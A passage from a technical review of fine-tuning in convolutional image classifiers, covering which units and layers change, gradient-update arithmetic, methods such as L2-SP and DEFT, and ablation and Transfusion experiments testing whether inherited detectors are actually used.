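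where D is the average absolute difference between two sets of weights, θ_A are the ImageNet weights, θ_B the weights after fine-tuning, and θ_r random starting weights. If the fine-tuned weights differ from the random ones by 0.030 on average and from the ImageNet ones by 0.003, T is 10. A high score means that ImageNet training had already brought the layer close to where it ended up.

On nearly every dataset, the score was low in the first layers, rose, and then fell towards the output. The first layer scored very low on all twelve datasets, even those of ordinary photographs. From the third layer on, the score fell with depth, as expected, on nine datasets. The other three were the ultrasound scans and two sets of tiny pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where fine detail looks very different from ImageNet's. For birds and flowers, Chen and colleagues also found that the loss was more sensitive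 to the weights of the first and last layers than to those in between, which means that training pushed harder to change those layers.

In the X-ray study, the first layer stayed most similar to the source. This may not contradict the result from Chen and colleagues, because they measured weights, whereas CKA compares activations. ResNet-50 normalises each channel after a convolution, so doubling all of a filter's weights would not change what the next layer receives. A filter could also keep detecting vertical edges but respond most strongly to different colours, as Szabó and colleagues saw in early layers. That would change what the filter detects, though less than the shift from white dogs to waterfalls. Other evidence also indicates that first layers need adjusting. The first layer was critical for chest X-rays, and Matsoukas and colleagues found large weight changes in the layers that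 first receive the picture, in both transformers and Inception networks.

Fine-tuning probably preserves a first-layer unit's general pattern but changes its exact tuning. In visualizations of first-layer activations on bird images, Chen and colleagues saw clearer edges and weaker responses to the background after fine-tuning.

In the study's regression over the twelve datasets, the amount of target data had the strongest effect on the network's average score, with a coefficient of −0.80, compared with −0.14 for the variety of the pictures and −0.02 for their distance from ImageNet. Distance may matter more than this suggests, because the number of training steps differed between datasets. Every network trained for 100 passes through its data in batches of 128, which meant about 94,000 weight updates on the largest dataset and fewer than 1,000 on the smallest. More updates can move the weights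 further, whatever the pictures show.

Chen and colleagues also calculated a version of the score that replaces θ_B in the numerator with the weights of a network trained from scratch for just as long. The smallest dataset then scored 6.9 and the largest 3.2, compared with 106 and 6.3 in the main version. The three influences explained only 26% of the variation between datasets, down from 90%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the unstable results of training from scratch, but the difference in the number of updates could be another reason. Fine-tuning for the same number of steps on samples of different sizes would help to decide between these explanations.

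### Spatial filters that work at every depth

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) raise the opposite challenge in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, arguing that even deep filters are general. They studied depthwise-separable networks, which divide a convolution into two steps. The depthwise step applies a separate small spatial filter to each channel. The pointwise step then computes weighted sums of the channels at each position. For example, a network could detect windows above wheels by using depthwise filters to shift or blur its window and wheel maps, then adding the maps in the pointwise step.

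Most of the weights are in the pointwise step. With 768 channels and 7 × 7 filters, the depthwise step has 49 × 768 = 37,632 weights and a simple pointwise step has 768² = 589,824, so the spatial filters make up 6% of the total.

Babaiee and colleagues repeated the experiment with man-made and natural classes on a network of this type called ConvNeXt Tiny. They copied and froze only the depthwise filters and trained everything else on the natural classes. Accuracy didn't fall at any depth:

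| Depthwise filters in the network for natural classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned on the natural classes | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made classes | 86.9% |
| Copied, but shuffled between layers | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three layers only and repeated | 86.9% |

Filters also transferred between very different datasets. A small ConvNeXt trained on photographs of cats and dogs classified 52.4% of test pictures correctly with its own depthwise filters frozen, and 61.9% with frozen filters from a network trained on food. Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, even when the pictures had little in common.

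*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes eight simple filters that can replace the learned ones throughout a ConvNeXt with almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. One blurs, another sharpens, and the remaining six compute differences between neighbouring positions. None of them detects a particular kind of object, such as a wheel or a dog. The filters determine how a unit combines nearby positions in its input, while the pointwise weights determine which inputs it combines.

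That largely resolves the conflict with the 2014 experiment. Yosinski and colleagues froze complete layers, so the units in them had to keep detecting the same things. Babaiee and colleagues let the pointwise weights change, so a specialised deep unit could turn from a car detector into a bird detector and keep the same general spatial filter.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) finds a similar division by comparing weights in ordinary convolutional networks. The main spatial patterns were nearly the same across all layers after the first and across networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also appeared in a network trained on ImageNet with random labels, so they can't be evidence that two networks detect the same objects. The weights that mix channels were similar across datasets well beyond the first few layers, but less so than the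 spatial patterns.

Freezing the pointwise weights reduced accuracy much more, but this doesn't prove that they are specialised. When Babaiee and colleagues froze a network's own pointwise weights and retrained the rest on the same food pictures, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. When they froze the depthwise filters instead, accuracy was 87.3%. Since the pictures were the same, the likely cause is co-adaptation, as in the 2014 control.

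One result conflicts with a simple rule about depth. Babaiee and colleagues also froze all 49 convolutional layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, including the weights that mix channels. When transferred between man-made and natural classes, the network kept 92.5% of its normal accuracy, far more than we would expect from the 25-point drop in the older network. Smaller ResNets kept much less, close to the 2014 result. All these ResNets have the same kind of shortcut connections between layers, so the shortcuts can't be the main reason for the difference. Larger networks may learn a wider range of detectors, some of which are useful for classes they weren't trained on.

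Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the procedure in a ResNet-18, freezing layers from the output backwards while the earlier ones trained. By the usual reasoning, the results would imply that late layers are general and early ones specialised. They therefore doubt the method, since accuracy might fall simply because more layers are frozen. The same-half control rules out that explanation for the 2014 network, where freezing six or seven layers barely reduced accuracy unless the layers came from a network trained on the other half. Running the same control on ResNets of different sizes would show how much of their accuracy loss comes from specialisation, and whether larger networks have more general late layers.

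## Why training rewrites some units and leaves others alone

Freezing and resetting whole layers shows where units tend to change, but not why one unit changes while another in the same layer doesn't. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the current pictures. We can write this step out in full for a simple unit.

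### The update to a single unit

Take a unit just below the final layer. It receives the numbers x from the layer before, has incoming weights w and a constant b, and outputs

h = max(0, w·x + b)

The final layer multiplies h by a weight v_k for each class k and adds the result to that class's score s_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j), and training minimises L = −log p_c, where c is the correct class.

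A small change in s_k changes L at the rate p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A change in h changes s_k at the rate v_k. A change in w changes h at the rate x if the unit is active, and not at all if it is inactive. Multiplying these rates and adding over the classes gives

∂L/∂w = x · Σₖ v_k (p_k − y_k) if the unit is active, and 0 if it is inactive.

Gradient descent subtracts this from w after multiplying it by the learning rate η:

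Δw = η · x · Σₖ v_k (y_k − p_k)

The sum is a single number, which we can call the unit's error signal. If it is positive, the unit will respond more strongly to this picture next time.

Suppose a wheel detector has inputs x = (1, 2, 0) on a picture of a bicycle, incoming weights of 0.5 each and b = 0, so its output is 1.5. The detector's outgoing weights to the two classes are 0.5 for "bicycle" and −0.5 for "mug". The network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.2, so the error signal is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weights become (0.58, 0.66, 0.5), and the output on this picture rises to 1.9. The third weight doesn't change because its input was zero.

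For a unit further from the output, v_k becomes the sensitivity of class score k to the unit's activation. For a convolutional channel, the updates from all positions add up. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives the same structure for a whole layer of features. The layers above determine the direction of the change in the features, and the class errors, which the paper calls "energy", limit its size.

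### Three reasons for a unit to stay as it was

A unit can keep its incoming weights because it never fires on the new images. A detector for dogs' faces might output 0 on every chest X-ray, so its gradient would always be zero.

A unit can also fire often but stay the same if its weights to the new final layer are all equal, including all zero, because the class errors y_k − p_k add up to zero. But the final layer is learning too, and each of these weights, v_k, changes by η · h · (y_k − p_k). So a unit that fires mainly on one class will soon gain influence, unless the network already classifies those pictures correctly.

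Finally, training may leave a unit alone because the unit already helps, and this is the only case that counts as reuse. The unit fires on the new images and affects the scores, but its error signals are small, or they average out because they are positive on some images and negative on similar ones.

In all three cases, the unit would respond to source pictures exactly as before if the earlier layers hadn't changed, so matching by index, correlation or concept label would not distinguish the cases. To tell them apart, we would also need to know how often the unit fires on target pictures and how much the class scores depend on it. Even then, a unit with a slight influence on the scores would be a borderline case. Once other units have learned to classify the training pictures, the errors shrink for every unit, so this one may stay the same because little error is left to change it.

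### How a unit gets a new role

A unit changes a lot if it fires on the new pictures, has different outgoing weights for different classes, and keeps getting error signals of the same sign. Since only pictures that already activate the unit can change it, its new role will probably have something in common with the old one.

This invented example is based on the AlexNet unit that switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. The unit starts with weights for whiteness, ears and vertical streaks, then receives ten updates from waterfall pictures, each with an error signal of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1.

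| | Input from a white dog | Input from a waterfall | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteness | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ears | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vertical streaks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The unit's response to the waterfall rises from 1.0 to 3.5, and its response to the dog from 1.5 to 2.5. Its concept label would change from dogs to waterfalls, although it now responds to white dogs more strongly than before. The waterfalls have no ears, so training on them does not reduce the unit's weight on ears. This may be why most of the relabelled AlexNet units moved to a concept that resembled the old one.

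### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the input x as fixed, but training also changes the earlier layers, so a unit with frozen weights can start responding to something else. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) tested this in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and then on house numbers. Choosing carefully which units to freeze preserved more of the network's CIFAR-100 accuracy than choosing at random, but only after cutting the connections from trainable units into frozen ones. With those connections in place, the careful choice had no clear advantage when 40% of units were frozen, and did worse than a random choice at 70%.

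Batch normalisation can change a unit's response even if its filter and inputs stay the same. It subtracts the average μ of the unit's weighted sum, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned γ and adds a learned β. In *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, Mobahi and Bartlett (2026) express this as effective weights γw/√(σ² + ε) and an effective constant β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a weighted sum of 3 becomes 1 if μ is 2 and σ is 1. If the new pictures raise μ to 4 and σ to 2, the same sum becomes −0.5 and the unit is silent.

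In one experiment, they took networks trained on 20 CIFAR-100 classes, froze every filter, and trained only γ, β and a new final layer on house numbers. Accuracy on the original classes fell to 5.4%, about what guessing would give, compared with 63.1% when they trained only the final layer.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those with no gradient. If the learning rate and decay rate were both 0.01, an unused unit's weights would shrink to 37% of their original size after 10,000 steps. If its bias b shrank in proportion, the unit's responses would still correlate perfectly with the old ones.

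The optimiser also affects which units change. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of its typical size. A weight whose gradient is steadily 0.001 then moves about as far as one whose gradient is steadily 1. A unit whose weights in the final layer are close to zero can therefore change substantially, although a unit that never fires still gets no gradient.

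Plain gradient descent changes layers with large gradients the most. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) found that models that did worse with plain gradient descent than with a version of Adam had large gradients in the embedding layer, the first layer of a vision transformer. Freezing that layer, which holds 0.7% of the weights in a base-sized transformer, closed 85% of the accuracy gap on images like the training images. The paper cautions that the large gradients may not have caused the gap.

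### How a random final layer distorts good features

Fine-tuning usually starts with a random final layer, and wrong weights there can weaken a detector that already works. By the formula, if the wheel detector's outgoing weights happened to be −0.5 for "bicycle" and 0.5 for "mug", its error signal would be −0.8, and the update would lower its output on the bicycle from 1.5 to 1.1.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that such changes can do lasting harm. They prove this for two-layer networks without ReLU. The features change only for the kinds of input in the training data, as with the wheel detector's third weight, and the final layer adapts to the changed features. The final layer then no longer fits the unchanged features that other inputs produce.

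Suppose a feature adds up evidence from wheels and handlebars, with a weight of 1 for each, and the correct output is the same sum. The final layer's weight starts at 0, and the training pictures show only wheels. Gradient descent with very small steps increases both the wheel weight and the final layer's weight until their product is 1, keeping the difference between their squares constant. The wheel weight ends at 1.27 and the final layer's weight at 0.79. Pictures of wheels now get the right output, but the handlebar weight is still 1, so a picture showing only handlebars gets 0.79 instead of 1. If we had trained the final layer alone, its weight would have reached 1 and both kinds of picture would get the right output. Fine-tuning all the weights afterwards would change nothing, because no error would remain.

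This suggests training the final layer first and then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues compared the three approaches on data like the training set and on ten test sets that differed from it:

| Method | Average accuracy, similar pictures | Average accuracy, different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the final layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the final layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

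The gap was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning all layers at once reached 55.5%, while training the final layer first reached 80.7%. Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used pictures unlike the training images to choose when to stop.

On one dataset of animals, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 for pictures similar to the training data and 0.0167 for different ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. Training the final layer first had a much clearer effect, reducing both distances by a factor of more than 15.

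Preserving features helps only if they are good. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning everything beat training only the final layer on the different pictures, by 71% to 66%. Ren and colleagues add that if the final layer is first trained until it makes no errors, fine-tuning has no errors left to use to improve the features. In one experiment, they adapted an ImageNet network to a smaller set of photographs, and stopping the final layer's training early gave the best results.

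They also swapped final layers between networks that had spent different amounts of time on this first stage. After little or no such training, a network's features didn't work well with the other networks' final layers. After longer training, the parts were almost interchangeable, so the features had probably kept much the same meaning.

Training the final layer first may only postpone the distortion. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a network that already has all but one of the features it needs, plus a spare unit with small weights. The best final layer at first gives the old units outgoing weights that compensate for the missing feature. These weights must change again once the spare unit starts learning, and the old units then change along with them. In a simulation with 20 old features, the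 distortion was about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning.

The old units stayed almost unchanged when the final layer learned much faster than the layer below. In that case, the spare unit changes first. If its incoming weight vector has length 0.1 instead of 1, the final layer compensates with an outgoing weight about ten times as large, which makes the gradient for the incoming weights ten times as large. A step of the same size also turns the shorter vector ten times as far, so the spare unit changes direction about 100 times as fast as the old ones. Weight decay may help create such spare units by shrinking unused units during the original training.

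*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the scale of the weights matters. In simplified linear networks, starting pretraining with smaller weights in earlier layers lets the network both reuse and refine its features during fine-tuning. Neither theory has been shown to describe full-sized image classifiers.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

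Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which makes little sense if the starting weights are already good. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pull them towards their starting values w⁰ instead. Their method, L2-SP, adds this penalty to the loss:

(α/2) ‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2) ‖w_new‖²

The first term covers the copied layers, and the second covers the new final layer. If the loss is roughly quadratic, then along a direction with curvature λ, the weights move a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the way from their starting values to the values that would be best without the penalty. With α = 1, they move 90% of the way if the curvature is 9, but only 9% if it is 0.1. Weights that have little effect on the new task's loss therefore stay close to their starting values.

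Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-101 pretrained on Places for the indoor scenes and on ImageNet for the other datasets. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on its original task after fine-tuning, measured with the old final layer reattached.

| New dataset | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Old-task loss, weight decay | Old-task loss, L2-SP |
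|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 pictures per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 pictures per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

They also measured how well each unit's activations before fine-tuning predicted its activations afterwards on the dog dataset. With L2-SP, R² (the share of variation explained) was close to 1 in the first layers and around 0.6 in the deepest. With weight decay, even some first-layer units changed noticeably, and R² was much lower in the deepest layers. The L2-SP network was also more accurate, so much of the change under weight decay was unnecessary for recognising dog breeds.

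L2-SP also makes it harder to interpret why a unit keeps its role, because the penalty may be the only thing keeping its weights near their starting values. A variant that penalises the movement of each channel as a whole could in principle have shown which channels needed to change, because it encourages the others to stay exactly at their starting weights. It performed poorly, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising the penalty.

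### Retraining selected filters and layers

In *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, Bianchi, Vendra and colleagues (2019) ran clean and distorted pictures through small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ranked each layer's filters by how much their activation maps differed between the two, and retrained the top 25%. When the blur or noise was moderate and there were few distorted pictures to train on, this worked better than retraining the least affected 25% or all the filters. Retraining all the filters worked better with more pictures or, in several tests, with severe distortion.

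Blur and noise affected mostly the same filters. In the first layer, they shared 6 of their 8 most affected filters for CIFAR-10, where chance would give about 2, and 19 of their 24 most affected for CIFAR-100, where chance would give about 6. These filters may be unusually fragile, or they may have larger activations, which leave more room for a difference.

Which layers need retraining depends on how the datasets differ. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time on small target datasets. For corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, retraining the first block worked best, reaching 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for retraining the whole network. When the classes stayed the same but contained different kinds of animal or object, retraining a middle block worked best.

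On a version of CIFAR-10 with only the labels renumbered, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, fine-tuning the last layer worked best. The best single-block result was 93.8%, against 85.9% for fine-tuning the whole network. Every hidden unit could keep detecting the same thing, and only its effect on the output had to change.

Another experiment damaged one part of the network with random noise. When the first block was damaged, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 48.0% for retraining only the third block. But when the last layer was damaged, retraining the third block gave 92.0%, about the same as retraining the last layer itself (91.8%). Undamaged units can therefore change to compensate for damage elsewhere.

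Lee and colleagues also set each layer's learning rate automatically, in proportion to the size of its gradient divided by the size of its weights. This matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets, and in the damage experiments it gave the damaged block the highest rates. In *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026) instead try many combinations of frozen blocks and learning rates, then vary the best ones. They report higher accuracy than the gradient rule across nine datasets. Both methods adjust whole layers or blocks, so they can't show which units within a layer or block needed to change.

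### Choosing individual units to protect

Mobahi and Bartlett protect the units that contribute most to the next layer, as measured by the size of a unit's outgoing weights and its typical activation. Their method, DEFT, freezes these units, cuts the connections into them from trainable units, and retrains the rest. When the task changed from CIFAR-100 to house numbers, DEFT reached 89.8% accuracy on the new task and kept 52.1% on the old one, compared with 94.1% and 7.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The low-contribution units could learn most of the new task while the others stayed fixed.

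Part of that advantage may come from comparing DEFT with ordinary fine-tuning that used unnecessarily large training steps. When Aguilar repeated the experiment and added ordinary fine-tuning at a twentieth of the learning rate, the fine-tuned model kept 32.6% on the old task without any frozen units. DEFT kept 13.9% with 40% of units frozen and 52.1% with 70% frozen.

Cutting connections is harder in a transformer because all layers read from and add to a shared set of activations. Aguilar instead scores individual weights by how much changing each one would disturb the output, and freezes those with the highest scores. When DINOv3 was trained to recognise 3D point clouds with only its attention layers frozen, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 72.8% to 9.7%. When 35% of the MLP weights were frozen as well, accuracy on ordinary images was 18.7% if those weights were chosen at random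 and 44.0% if they were chosen by score. Accuracy on point clouds was about 88% either way, so the network could learn the new task without changing the weights that mattered most for the old one.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its method retrains only about 5% of a network's neurons and favours those with large weights. On image classification, this beat retraining random or small-weight neurons by up to 90.7 percentage points. But the method was evaluated only on the new task, and when retraining so few neurons, it makes sense to choose those with a large effect on the output. DEFT retrains many more units and is designed to preserve performance on the old task. Networks can learn a new task with either method, so the units that change in ordinary fine-tuning may not be the only ones that could have learned it.

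## Does a kept role show that transfer took place?

A wheel detector can survive fine-tuning because it never fires on the new pictures, because it has no influence on the class scores, or because it helps. Even if it helps, the network might have learned an equally good detector from the new pictures alone. To show that transfer took place, we need to show that the fine-tuned network uses the detector and that inheriting it made the network better.

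Freiesleben includes use in his definition of representation. By his standard, a unit represents wheels if it activates on wheels and if removing it takes away what wheels contribute to the prediction. Testing the second condition requires ablation.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify the 365 kinds of scene in the Places dataset. They set chosen units to zero without retraining the network or changing anything else. They measured how well it could tell one kind of scene from all the others, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

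For ski resorts, the four most important of the last convolutional layer's 512 units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
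| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore enough to recognise most ski resorts, and without them the network could hardly recognise any. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and tested their removal on separate ones, so the ranking didn't just pick up chance effects. On average across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene brought its score down to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

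The same network had a unit that detected aeroplanes. On ImageNet, which wasn't used to train the network, a threshold on this unit separated pictures of aeroplanes from other pictures with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The unit can therefore detect aeroplanes in a new dataset without fine-tuning. This experiment doesn't test whether a network fine-tuned on ImageNet would use the unit.

Removing one unit can sharply lower a network's accuracy on particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a bed detector from an AlexNet trained on Places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel detector lowered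 accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part of the object. These networks were trained from scratch, so the results show that units that detect a clear concept can matter, but not that inherited ones do.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Some of that could be chance, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if removing a unit has no systematic effect. Each class has 200 validation pictures. If removing a unit randomly turned about 10 correct answers per class into errors and about 10 errors into correct answers, the worst-hit class would typically lose 6 or 7 points. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random mixtures of units.

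### Selective units that hardly matter

It would be convenient if we could tell which units matter from their responses alone. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a measure of class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on bicycles and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A unit that fires on only one class has a selectivity of 1.

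Morcos and colleagues ablated units and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

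These results differ from the bed and waterfall results largely because Morcos and colleagues measured performance over all classes together. A 23-point loss on youth hostels lowers average accuracy over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, and small gains on other classes can cancel it. When Zhou and colleagues looked at the worst-hit class instead, removing selective units did tend to cause larger drops.

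Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a unit detects a part. Suppose a wheel detector's activation in a ten-class dataset averages 4 on bicycles, buses and cars and 1 on the other seven classes. Its selectivity is only 0.41, although it may detect wheels perfectly. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels, so their result may not apply to such features.

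A unit's concept labels give some information about how the network uses it. A simple classifier used a unit's overlap with each Network Dissection concept to predict which of the 365 scenes would be hurt most by removing the unit. It was right for 38.7% of units in networks it had not been trained on, which is far better than guessing but not accurate enough to replace ablation.

### How redundancy hides a unit's use

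Suppose two wheel detectors each add 3 to the bicycle score, nothing else contributes to it, and the score for "mug" is 2. "Bicycle" wins 6 to 2 with both detectors on and 3 to 2 with either one off, but loses 2 to 0 with both off. Turning the detectors off one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither, although it can't recognise the bicycle without at least one of them.

Some training methods encourage this kind of redundancy. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and a network can limit the damage by storing the same information in several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one of its units did much less damage than it had without dropout, while removing units from the preceding layer did more. A small effect from ablating a wheel detector may therefore reflect how the network was trained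 more than whether it uses wheels.

One remedy is to remove several units together. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made hardly any difference. But the units that matter most for bicycles may include detectors for frames or roads. To test whether the network uses wheels, an experimenter should choose units that respond similarly to wheels, rather than those whose removal lowers accuracy most.

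The value that replaces a unit's output matters too. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be because many units already output zero on most pictures, while fixing a wheel unit at its average adds weak evidence for wheels on every picture.

Even a perfect ablation shows only what a finished network depends on. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating single units can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Ablation also can't show whether a fine-tuned network needed to inherit its wheel detector, because other units might have learned to do the same job if the detector had been missing when fine-tuning began.

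### Detectors that would have emerged anyway

In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet experiment, about half the units kept their labels, yet the fine-tuned network had almost the same accuracy as one trained from scratch.

A network that starts from random weights learns its own detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on scenes three more times from different random weights. All three networks reached about 50% accuracy and had similar numbers of concept detectors. In the network whose training they followed, one unit was already detecting snowy mountains after 2,446 of the 300,000 training steps. So even if a fine-tuned network inherited its snow detector, it might have learned one anyway before completing 1% of its training.

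This argument works even if the from-scratch control learns different detectors. If the control reached the same accuracy by using ski lifts instead of snow, that would still show that inheriting the snow detector wasn't necessary, at least for pictures like those in the test set.

However, inheritance can change which pictures a network classifies correctly, and a comparison of overall accuracy may miss much of this change. Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks' mistakes picture by picture. Two networks fine-tuned from the same source made similar mistakes, while a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch differed more often. The pictures that only the from-scratch network got right were mostly ambiguous, whereas those that only the fine-tuned network got right included many easy ones.

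### Faster training on scrambled pictures

The fine-tuned network may do better or learn faster than the control for reasons other than inherited detectors. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this by destroying the content that detectors respond to. They cut the target pictures, which included photographs, clip art and quick drawings, into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks leave parts of objects recognisable, while single-pixel blocks preserve only the picture's mix of colours. In the most extreme version, they also shuffled the red, green and blue values separately. They then trained networks on the scrambled pictures, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights.

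Smaller blocks reduced the final accuracy of both kinds of network. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of the ImageNet weights also shrank. We would expect this if much of the advantage came from detectors for edges, parts and objects, which can't work as usual on scrambled pixels. On quick drawings, which look least like ImageNet pictures, the advantage did not shrink in this way.

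Training speed gave a different result. Networks that started with ImageNet weights learned scrambled pictures nearly as fast as intact ones, while networks that started with random weights slowed down drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the speed advantage doesn't depend on feature reuse, and attribute it to what they call low-level statistics.

This conclusion is a little too strong. Some inherited detectors, such as a filter that responds to reddish areas, can still work on scrambled pictures. Neyshabur and colleagues also measured speed by average accuracy on the training pictures, which a network can increase by memorising those pictures. But the experiment does show that inherited weights can make training faster even when there are no wheels for a wheel detector to detect, so a faster start is not evidence that any particular object or part detector was useful.

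### Transfusion

A fine-tuned network inherits the size of its pretrained weights, which has nothing to do with what the network detects. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) isolated the effect of weight size by using random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the ImageNet weights. Matsoukas and colleagues later adopted this control.

They used this method on photographs of the retina, where the task was to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random picture with the disease above a random one without it. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

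| Training pictures | Random weights | Random weights of ImageNet's size | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not given | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| About 250,000 | 96.4% | not given | 96.7% |

With 10,000 pictures, ImageNet weights improved the score by 1.5 points, and the right weight size alone accounted for 1.1 of those points. With 100,000 pictures, ImageNet weights gave almost no advantage. The right size also accounted for part of the increase in training speed on both retinal photographs and chest X-rays. One possible reason is that shorter weight vectors turn faster during training, an effect Boursier and Flammarion described.

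Inherited detectors did speed up training, mainly in the lowest layers. When Raghu and colleagues copied the ImageNet weights one part of the network at a time, the first layer gave the largest gain. Many of its filters are Gabor filters, which detect stripes or edges at a particular angle and width. Filters calculated from a formula, without training, worked just as well in the first layer, so the network gained nothing extra from having learned them on photographs.

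The study also shows why survival is weak evidence of usefulness. After a ResNet-50 was trained on retinal images from random weights, its first-layer filters still looked much like they had at the start. Those filters held no knowledge from another dataset, so such knowledge can't explain their survival. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the network was larger than the task required. A much smaller network changed more, and fine-tuning erased some of the Gabor filters it had inherited from pretraining. Before crediting fine-tuning with preserving useful units, an experimenter should check how well random units survive in a network of the same size.

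How much the size of the weights explains varies widely among the datasets that Matsoukas and colleagues tested:

| Network and dataset | Random weights | Random weights of ImageNet's size | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 327,680 tissue samples | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
| ResNet-50, 25,331 skin lesions | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| DeiT-S, 3,662 retinas | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 |

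On tissue samples, the size of the weights explains almost the whole gain. On skin lesions, random weights of the right size did slightly worse than ordinary random weights, so the gain must have come from something else in the ImageNet weights, most likely their detectors. The control is worth including in any study of fine-tuning because we can't predict which case will apply.

### Inherited detectors that do harm

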